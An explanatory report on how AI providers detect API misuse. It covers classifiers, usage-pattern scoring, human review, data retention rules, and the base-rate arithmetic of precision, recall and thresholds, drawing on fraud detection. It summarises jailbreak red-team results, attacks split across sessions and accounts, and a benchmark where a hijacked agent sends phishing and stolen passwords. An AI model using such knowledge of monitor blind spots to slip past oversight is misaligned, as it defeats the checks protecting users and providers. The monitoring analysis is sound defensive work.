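One flag is weak evidence of misuse by a customer that sends many requests. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, an innocent business that sends 2,000 requests a day will get about one flag a day. Microsoft therefore also scores each customer's pattern of use. The score reflects how often the classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts, and the trend and urgency of the pattern. Microsoft's description doesn't include the weights or the threshold.

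Such a score can flag legitimate customers and miss harmful ones. A company that moderates comments for a newspaper will send in a steady flow of hateful text written by other people. It will look bad on both frequency and severity, so its only protection is the lack of any sign of intent. A fraudster whose letters all look like ordinary bank letters will look harmless on frequency and severity, despite intending to defraud people.

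Account behaviour provides evidence of misuse that doesn't depend on how requests are worded. Anthropic compares spikes in activity with typical use and tries to block fraudulent account creation. Payment and location details could also help, since a stolen card might link several accounts, or requests made with a customer's key might suddenly start coming from another continent. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic don't explain on their monitoring pages whether or how they use such details. These signals also have innocent explanations, because a firm's traffic can jump when it launches a product, and its employees travel.

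Another approach is to have a model summarise what each user has been doing. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe such a system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic built it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The same request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that fakes interest in advertisements. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern, with a harm level and references to specific interactions that a reviewer can check.

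Anthropic's staff checked a sample of single-interaction summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that wasn't on its list. This partly answers the objection that scanning finds only the misuse someone predicted, although the model's instructions for unlisted harms covered only overtly harmful use.

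### Second review and human investigators

Microsoft may select flagged content for a second review, which an AI model carries out by default. The model checks the earlier finding against the flagged prompts and answers. The monitoring system doesn't store content reviewed this way. A stronger model can correct a crude first judgment, but it can't supply missing facts, such as whether a phishing email is for a security trainer or a criminal.

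When automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, authorised Microsoft employees confirm or correct the finding. They can see content only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access. If they confirm abuse above a certain threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. Anthropic has similar limits for its most capable models. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and a log that they can't alter records each access, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

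Human reviewers' time is the scarcest resource, so a person may never see a case that scores just below the threshold. Investigators can find some of the accounts that classifiers miss by using outside sources. Anthropic's staff compare their records with industry reports and watch social media and hacker forums for signs of misuse.

### Blocking now and investigating later

Some checks run while the customer waits for an answer, and others run afterwards. Microsoft treats these as separate systems. Its Guardrails, formerly called content filters, can block harmful material as the model processes a request. Its abuse monitoring looks for recurring behaviour and can lead to action against the customer. Customers have to apply separately to change each one. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter safeguards also lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers.

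Real-time blocks and investigations can tolerate different error rates because their mistakes have different consequences. A block takes effect before anyone can check it, so each false alarm denies an innocent user an answer. An investigation can start from much weaker evidence, since the customer won't notice a false flag that a reviewer dismisses. But the final decision in an investigation needs to be more reliable than a block, because closing a business's account does far more damage than refusing one request.

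For the same reason, the first stage of a real-time system can make many mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's design for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. Out of every 100,000 queries, the first stage, a probe, sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 50 (0.05%). The probe could be wrong about nearly all the queries it passed on without affecting users, because the second stage would clear them.

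The harm from a missed request also depends on the type of misuse. A ban can't take back useful help with a biological weapon, so blocking the answer is especially important. A fraud campaign needs many letters, so an investigation that ends it after the first hundred can still protect most of the people it would have reached.

### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

A system that checks each request alone and then discards it can act only on what that request contains. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters in August 2026 that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about its security tools in another. Neither question is alarming alone, but together they could help reveal a cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

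Checking each request separately loses information. Suppose a customer sends ten requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely to send as an ordinary customer. One request doubles the odds that the customer is an attacker. If the ten are independent pieces of evidence, together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. Odds that started at 1 to 100,000 rise to about 1 to 100, which may justify a closer look but not a ban. A system that checks each request separately never gets beyond 1 to 50,000. The real gain from combining requests would be smaller, because a security consultant who sends one such request will probably send the others as well, so the requests are not fully independent.

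*Magnet* (2026) provides experimental support for combining evidence. It tested misuse spread across multiple sessions, covering several subject areas and model families, and found that checks on individual sessions fail because no single session contains the whole goal. It recommends that providers track what a user has obtained over time instead of trying to work out the user's intent.

Misuse is harder still to catch when an attacker spreads it across several accounts, because the provider first has to notice that the accounts' activity is related. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a service with tens of thousands of users and an attacker who can open new accounts. Standard monitors score each request using only its own context, which generally works well when the misuse is visible there. The proposed monitor keeps information from earlier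 requests and can connect activity in different accounts.

Looking for such patterns requires someone to keep the data for a while. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Both companies have announced designs that search for patterns while limiting who can read the content.

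### Four companies' rules

The large providers all scan traffic automatically, but they differ in what they keep. Google may log cloud customers' prompts after a classifier detects something suspicious, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page for those customers, last updated in August 2025. For the Gemini API, which developers can use without Google's wider cloud service, Google keeps all prompts and answers for 55 days, according to a separate page also titled *Abuse monitoring*.

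By default, OpenAI logs all API use, including prompts, answers and classifier results, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI firm that works with the life sciences industry. Anthropic has had stricter rules since June 2026 for models that it considers riskier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which have included Claude Fable 5.2 since November.

| Service | What the provider scans | What triggers logging | Who reviews | Who can opt out |
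|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Prompts, answers and patterns of use | Signs of abuse can lead to storage for human review | An AI model by default, then Microsoft staff if necessary | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in certain programs can apply |
| Google Cloud | Use of Google's own language models | Suspicious activity that a classifier detects | Google staff | Invoiced accounts are exempt from logging, and others can apply |
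| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | All use | Google staff, after a flag | The page lists no opt-out |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers | All use, by default | Automated systems, with no staff access to content under ZDR | Customers with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's Fable models | Prompts and answers | All use, by default | Automated systems, then a few approved staff if necessary | Some business customers, for a limited time |

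What triggers logging affects what an investigator can find later. If a provider starts logging only after a flag, the customer's earlier requests may be gone. A provider that keeps everything for 55 days can look back at those requests, and can also check a complaint about a conversation that no classifier flagged. Google uses both approaches, in different products, so the choice between them isn't purely technical.

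Opting out usually ends storage and human review but leaves some scanning in place. Microsoft may still use AI models to check an exempt customer's prompts and answers as they pass through, and may limit the customer's access if it finds severe or repeated abuse. It warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Anthropic runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic, including that of customers with zero data retention. Exemptions tend to go to established businesses. Microsoft requires most applicants to have an account team and may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

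### How well the classifiers work

Most published measurements concern false alarms and added computation. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that increase with the later version's refusal rate of 0.05% and reports a drop of 87%. The first version also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

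That comparison overstates the new system's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries in production traffic, and the new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that. An intermediate design with two stages but no probe refused fewer queries than the new system, 0.036%. The saving in computing is more impressive, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the older design, or roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model itself.

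Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all queries. Some of the 50 refusals per 100,000 may have been correct, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate. The figure also applies to only one subject, weapons of mass destruction. A provider that ran ten such classifiers for ten kinds of misuse could refuse up to ten times as many queries.

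Evidence on how much these systems catch comes mainly from tests. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Testers spent over 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the new version. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. This is encouraging, because few real users are likely to try as hard. But it doesn't show that the new design is more robust than the intermediate one, in which testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would expect to find one or two in 198,000.

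Kramár and colleagues tested Google's probes on prompts about cyberattacks. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error rate was lower than either achieved alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The table shows how often the probe and two language models were wrong on some of the test sets.

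| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Flagged a legitimate security question | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Missed a short attack prompt | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed an attack that developed over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |

The probe flagged legitimate security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. This partly reflects a deliberate choice that leaves security professionals with more of the errors. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they treated a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, so leaving ordinary users alone matters most.

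These tests don't measure recall on real misuse, and providers rarely publish that figure. Experts wrote or selected many of the attack prompts, and real offenders may ask for different things and word their requests differently. Sumers and colleagues calculated precision and recall for their summaries of users' behaviour against human judgments, but didn't publish the results.

Having people read unflagged conversations would help to measure recall, but Sumers and colleagues note that it raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale. The rarity of serious misuse makes measurement harder. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, so finding none would reveal little about recall.

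### What scanning can't see

When a cloud company resells another developer's model, the evidence of misuse is split between the two companies. Microsoft promises Azure customers that OpenAI and other developers won't receive their prompts, so OpenAI can't compare a suspicious ChatGPT user with a similar Azure customer unless Microsoft shares information about the case. Anthropic has closed part of this gap by applying its retention rules to its most capable models on every cloud that offers them. But Anthropic says that data from Amazon's Bedrock service stays with Amazon, and data from Google's platform stays with Google. Google's monitoring rules for cloud customers cover only Google's language models, so monitoring of other developers' models on the same platform depends on separate arrangements.

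A provider can tell a customer's users apart only if the customer identifies them. Anthropic asks businesses that send user identifiers to hash them, so that they don't reveal who anyone is. Microsoft offers a report on potentially abusive users, which also relies on information the customer sends. Without that information, a tutoring app with one persistent offender among 50,000 students may look like a large customer with a very low rate of harmful requests.

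A provider can read all of a customer's traffic and still be unable to tell whether dual-use work is malicious. Defenders look for the same software weaknesses as attackers, and Kramár and colleagues found that this similarity was a major obstacle to accurate detection. Anthropic restricts some of this work, including searching for vulnerabilities, and lets security professionals apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program. Applicants can provide information that a prompt lacks, such as evidence of who they are and why they need the help. Legitimate researchers without an employer or credentials may find it harder to qualify, and an attacker can still gain control of an approved account.

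AI providers can't scan the use of open-weight models that people run privately, for example to make a deepfake of a colleague, because they never receive the traffic. A cloud company that only rents out the hardware can see how much computing a customer uses, but it would have to inspect the customer's software to read the prompts.

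## Calculating detection rates and false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them are misusing its models. Its scan has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative. The scan flags 900 of the 1,000 misusing accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, or 9,999 accounts. Only 900 of the 10,899 flagged accounts are misusing the models, so the scan's precision is about 8%.

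### Why most flags are wrong

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of numbers. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Misusing accounts that the scan flags make up b × r of all accounts, and innocent accounts that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the misusing share of everything flagged:

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example this is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or 8.3%.

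The rule is easier to follow in odds. Before the scan, the odds that a given account is misusing the service are 1 to 9,999. The scan is 900 times as likely to flag a misusing account as an innocent one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 11. A flag is very strong evidence, but misuse is so rare that the flagged customer is still probably innocent.

Cutting the false positive rate would raise precision much more than improving recall would. A false positive rate of 0.01% would raise precision to 47%, while catching all 1,000 misusing accounts would raise it only to 9%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects network break-ins. In his example, a small office's computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders.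 Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to them.

The number of false alarms also depends on what the false positive rate is a share of. Axelsson counted log records, while the example above counts accounts. If a scan wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. Across 10 million such accounts, that would be about 950,000 innocent customers instead of 10,000. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is a share of queries, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1% of accounts in the example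 above.

### Which innocent customers get flagged

A false positive rate is an average, and some customers face a much higher rate. Suppose 100,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security professionals, and the scan flags 5% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but about half of the false flags fall on 1% of the customers.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that detects when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, and measured how the mix of harmless cases affects precision. With attacks making up 2% of cases, one detector had a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were deliberately difficult. With a mixture, it was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. The same detector did fairly well on a standard measure of how reliably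 it ranked attacks above harmless cases, scoring 0.879 out of 1. That measure doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector can score well on it even when most of its alerts are false.

Test sets also tend to contain far more misuse than real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on a set of conversations with 582 harmful examples and 583 harmless ones. On a set like that, the scan in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. The paper avoids this problem by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate of at most 10%. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a provider that flagged 10% of its innocent accounts would have a million false flags to deal with.

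### Adding a second review

If a second review, by staff or a stronger model, upholds 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, 855 misusing accounts and about 200 innocent ones stay flagged. Precision rises to 81%, but recall falls to 85.5% because the reviewers wrongly clear 45 misusing accounts.

The table shows what happens if misuse is ten times rarer or ten times more common while the scan and the reviewers stay the same. The last column is based on an assumed ten minutes per review.

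| Misusing accounts | True flags | False flags | Precision of the scan | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Precision after review | Review time per true flag upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 86 | 200 | 30% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 855 | 200 | 81% | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% | 8,550 | 200 | 98% | 22 minutes |

About 200 innocent customers are accused in every row, but the number of offenders varies. A process that works well against common fraud can therefore produce mostly false accusations when used to find something as rare as weapons research. Because a provider rarely knows which row matches its own traffic, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a plausible range of base rates instead of a single one.

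The most optimistic number in the example is the 2% of false flags that reviewers uphold. The scan has already passed over the easy innocent cases, so reviewers never see them. If reviewers upheld 10% of the false flags, about 1,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged after review, and precision would be 46%. A model that reviews the flags may also make the same mistakes as the scan, especially if it was trained on similar data.

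### Choosing a threshold

A provider that lowers its threshold catches more misuse but flags more innocent customers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent prepared biology requests to two models with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, although the models also differ in other ways. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of a million requests Astra would stop 167 more harmful ones than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

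Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turned this comparison into a formula. In a simplified version, p is the probability that a customer is misusing the service, H is the harm that acting would prevent if so, and W is the harm it would do if the customer is innocent. Leaving the customer alone has an expected cost of p × H, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Acting is better when

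p > W / (W + H)

It can therefore be right to act against someone who is probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card purchase. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, loses $20 by refusing an honest one, earns 2% by approving an honest one, and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, and a $100 purchase if it is above about 15%.

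An AI provider can choose between several responses, and each has its own threshold. The harms in this table are guesses in arbitrary units.

| Response | Harm if the customer is innocent (W) | Harm prevented if the customer is guilty (H) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Block the account | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Report to the police | 900 | 100 | 90% |

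A mistaken warning briefly annoys an innocent customer, while a mistaken police report could lead to a search of their home. In the running example, a flag from the scan alone means an 8% chance of misuse, which justifies a warning but not a block. After the second review the chance is 81%, enough for a block but not a police report. Further evidence that is about twice as likely to come from an offender as from an innocent customer would take it past 90%. These percentages are averages over many accounts, so staff deciding on a particular account should also use what they know about it. US providers are legally required to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, regardless of the formula's result.

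H includes only the harm that the response would prevent, so it is small if the offender can easily open another account or already has the answer they wanted.

The formula can give absurd results when H is enormous. If blocking someone who wants a biological weapon were worth 10 million units, the threshold for a block would be 0.0003%. An account the scan didn't flag still has about a 0.001% chance of misusing the service, so the formula implies that the provider should block everyone. The 10 million figure is probably too high. Most people who ask about such weapons would fail to make one, so the average harm prevented by a block is far smaller than the harm of an attack. People who disagree about that average will also disagree about the threshold, and better classifiers won't resolve that disagreement.

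A classifier's score is also not necessarily the p in the formula. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If such a classifier gives an account a 99% chance of misuse, those 99-to-1 odds assume that half of all accounts are misusing the service. Elkan shows how to adjust for a different base rate. If only 1 in 10,000 accounts is misusing the service, the odds become about 1 to 100, so a score of 99% means a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless use each look the same in training as in live traffic.

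Limited reviewer time further restricts the choice of threshold. At ten minutes each, the 10,899 flags would take about 1,800 hours to review. A provider with only 600 hours would have to raise its threshold or leave most of the flags unread. Small errors in setting the threshold can also add many false alarms. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, analysts get 750, though a test with equal numbers of good and bad messages would hardly show the difference.

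A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies that set how long to wait before responding. OpenAI takes a course between acting and waiting with Astra, which refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk. Because those accounts have a higher base rate of misuse, the stricter setting refuses fewer innocent people for each offender it stops than it would if applied to every account.

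### Estimating recall from random samples

Reviewers can measure precision by checking a random sample of flagged accounts, but to measure recall they also need to know how much misuse the scan missed.

Overall accuracy is no substitute for precision and recall. In the running example, a scan that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% of accounts correctly. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall.

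The most direct method is to have people read a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample has to be huge when misuse is rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that if 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, reviewers need to label 95,941 items to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. Getting within 10% takes 383,762. In the running example, the scan misses 100 accounts out of nearly 10 million, or 1 in 100,000. For the 20% margin, the same formula gives a sample of about 9.6 million accounts. Correcting for sampling from a limited population reduces this to about 4.9 million, or about half of the provider's customers.

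A smaller sample can at least rule out very low recall. If reviewers read 100,000 unflagged accounts and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 unflagged accounts involved misuse. That would mean fewer than 300 missed accounts and a recall of at least 75%. At ten minutes per account, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, nine times as long as reviewing every flag, and almost all of the people whose conversations they read would be innocent.

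Sampling more heavily where misuse is more likely can reduce the number of labels needed. Wei and colleagues sorted content into bands by classifier score, sampled from each band and weighted the results by band size. On news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit forums, the saving was between 15% and 42%. They also estimated that Reddit's moderators removed at most 10% of personal attacks on a politics forum and 84% on a legal advice forum, so recall can differ a lot even within one service.

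Sampling unflagged accounts by classifier score works less well for misuse that the classifier can't recognise. Suppose reviewers divide the unflagged accounts into the 100,000 with the highest scores and the other 9.9 million, then read 10,000 from each group. Each offender they find represents 10 accounts in the high-scoring group but about 990 in the low-scoring group, so finding one in the low-scoring group could raise the estimate from under 100 to over 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but someone who writes convincing fake bank letters will probably be in the low-scoring group, where it is least reliable.

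*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It samples items in proportion to their views and risk scores, and a language model labels them at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting complaints would have been a poor way to track how much policy-violating content people saw.

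Using a model as the labeller creates another base-rate problem. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it finds are false. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

True share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f and r are the labeller's own false positive rate and recall. If f is 0.1%, r is 90%, and the labeller marks 0.19% of items as violations, the true share is about 0.1%. But if the true share were 1 in 100,000, the labeller would make about 100 false findings for each true one, and a tiny error in the estimate of f would exceed the true share.

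### Planting test accounts

Because real misuse is rare, a provider can test its scan on staged misuse, which doesn't require anyone to read innocent customers' conversations. Testers open accounts, behave like offenders and count how many of the accounts the scan flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, its recall on the planted accounts is 90%, give or take about four percentage points.

It is hard to make planted accounts resemble real ones. Suppose the scan catches 90% of planted accounts, but only 60% of real offenders behave as the testers did. If the other 40% use subtler methods that the scan catches half the time, its true recall is 74%. Planting more accounts of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise without correcting it.

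OpenAI has published results from a similar test that uses conversations instead of accounts. The test set combines borderline or apparently high-risk cases from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators and synthetic examples. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the system may do better on ordinary misuse. However, the set can include only misuse that someone has noticed or imagined. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate alongside these figures, so readers can't use them to calculate precision.

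Test cases also show whether a flag comes in time. In one of the conversations that Pramod and colleagues built, an AI agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Ordinary recall counts a flag at message 71 as a success, although the attacker already has the passwords. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a success only if it is the monitor's first and comes after the agent first commits to a harmful action but before the attack is complete. On attacks split into innocent-looking steps, even monitors that were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones did poorly by this measure.

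A provider could test its complaint desk in the same way, by reporting its own planted accounts and counting how many reports lead to action. That would measure the last step in the complaint process, but not whether real victims notice the harm or find the complaint form.

### Comparing scans with complaints

A provider that uses both scanning and complaints can estimate the total amount of misuse from the overlap between what each method finds. Biologists developed this technique, capture-recapture, to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases that official records miss. Suppose a provider investigates and confirms misuse by 800 accounts found through scanning and 50 found through complaints, with 40 accounts on both lists.

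Scanning found 40 of the 50 accounts in the complaints, or 80%. If those 50 are typical, it found 80% of all misusing accounts, and the total is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. In general:

Total = (found by scanning × found by complaints) / found by both

With a total of 1,000 accounts, scanning has a recall of 80% and complaints have a recall of 5%. Together they found 810 accounts and missed 190. The total is estimated from only 50 complaints, so by chance alone it could plausibly be between about 900 and 1,200.

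A larger problem is that the 50 are probably not typical. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which compared two lists of deaths, sets out conditions for the method, including that being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other and that everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list. Blatant misuse breaks these conditions because both classifiers and victims recognise it more easily. Similarly, milder cases of whooping cough are less likely to be tested and reported, according to *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*.

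The next table shows how wrong the estimate can be. It assumes that 800 offenders are blatant and 1,200 are subtle, and that the two methods find offenders independently within each group.

| | Real number | Found by scanning | Found by complaints | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 800 | 720 | 44 | about 40 |
| Subtle | 1,200 | 80 | 6 | fewer than 1 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **800** | **50** | **40** |

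The provider sees only the totals for accounts it has found, which are still 800, 50 and 40. It again estimates that there are 1,000 offenders and that scanning has a recall of 80%, but there are really 2,000 offenders and the true recall is 40%. The estimate leaves out any misuse that neither method could ever detect, such as a private request about weapons in wording that the classifier doesn't recognise.

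Other errors push the estimate up instead. If scanning leads to a quick ban, the offender may never harm anyone who could complain, which makes the overlap too small. The overlap is also too small if staff can't link a complaint about a letter to the account used to write it. If they failed to match 10 of the 40 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. An offender who opens a new account after each ban can also be counted several times.

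A provider can't detect these problems from two lists alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used the method, recommends at least three sources. For an AI provider, the third could be tips from banks or a list of accounts named in police investigations. If the provider has only two lists and most of its complaints are about blatant misuse, it should probably treat the result as a minimum.

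### False alarms among complaints

Mistaken and malicious complaints are false positives too. If people report 500 of the 10 million accounts and 50 of those are misusing the service, a provider that banned every reported account would wrongly ban 450, or nine out of ten of those it banned.

Among reported accounts, 1 in 10 is misusing a model, compared with 1 in 10,000 among all accounts. This makes even a crude test useful on reported accounts, such as one that catches 70% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of innocent accounts.

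| Method | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude check on all accounts | 700 | about 500,000 | 0.1% |
| Scan of all accounts | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Scan, then second review | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Crude check on reported accounts | 35 | about 22 | 61% |

The crude check's false positive rate is 50 times the scan's, but its flags are far more likely to be right when someone has already complained about the account. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because some innocent customers who are reported do work that looks suspicious, and others have a rival who has tried to make them look guilty. If the check wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent customers who are reported, precision would fall to 28%.

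But the check on reported accounts has low recall, finding only 35 of the 1,000 offenders. A provider can get some of the same benefit without waiting for complaints by scanning more closely where misuse is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers of money. For a hosted model, that could mean running a more intrusive check only on requests about dangerous pathogens, if a cheaper test can identify them.

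## How payment fraud systems combine scoring with complaints

Card fraud systems combine scanning with complaints. Software looks for suspicious payments, cardholders dispute the fraud it missed, and the bank trains its next model on the results of both. This works because victims can see the charge on a statement, know which company to call and have a good chance of getting their money back.

### One payment, from approval to dispute

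Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a €300 phone from an online shop. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe how a company they worked with processes such payments. Computers first make routine checks, such as whether the card is active and the price is within its spending limit. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. These rules have to work almost instantly, so they use only the few details that come with the request and ignore the cardholder's history. They also have to be very precise, because each false alarm turns away an honest customer. The thief's purchase triggers none of them, so it goes through.

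The closer analysis starts after approval. Software compares the purchase with the cardholder's past behaviour, such as her average spending and the location of her last purchase. Rules written by experts and a trained model each give the payment a score. One rule might give 0.95 out of 1 to a payment made within an hour of another on a different continent. Investigators review the riskiest payments and call the cardholders. If this cardholder says she never bought a phone, the bank blocks the card and the investigators check its other recent payments. Other systems score payments before approval. Visa and Mastercard, for example, sell such scores to banks.

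If the software doesn't flag the purchase, the cardholder may find it on her statement weeks later and dispute it. Her bank can then start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The shop can contest this, for instance with proof of delivery. Under the network's rules, the shop often bears the loss for an online purchase, unless the bank had authenticated the buyer.

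The investigator's call and the dispute each give the bank a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent, which it can use for training. If nobody disputes a payment within a certain time, such as a month, the bank labels it genuine.

### A budget of 100 cards a day

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested fraud models on two sets of online payments by European cardholders. The first had 21.8 million payments from 2013 and early 2014, 0.19% of them fraudulent, and the second had 54.8 million from 2014 and 2015, 0.24% of them fraudulent. After consulting the company, they assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger set averaged about 185,000 payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent.

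If the number of daily checks is fixed, the software can rank the payments and send investigators the cards at the top. Its precision on those cards then matters more than its performance on all payments. On the larger set, the best model had a precision of 77% counted by payment but 37% counted by card. Thieves often use a card several times, so several correct alerts can lead to the same victim. Investigators call cardholders, so the figure by card is closer to what they would experience, with more than 60 of their 100 daily checks on cards with no fraud. The model still did far better than chance, since a random sample of 100 payments would usually contain no fraud.

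More daily checks help modestly. In the smaller set, the best model found 40% of the fraudulent cards that a perfect model could have found with 100 checks a day. With 300 checks a day, it found 48%.

### Late and lopsided labels

Many studies of fraud detection assume that the bank learns by the next day whether each payment was fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead assumed that investigators' findings arrive daily and all other labels arrive a week late. The table shows how the choice of training data affected precision in the larger set.

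| What the model learned from | Precision by payment | Precision by card |
|---|---|---|
| All payments, with labels a week late | 57% | 25% |
| All payments, with immediate labels (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% |
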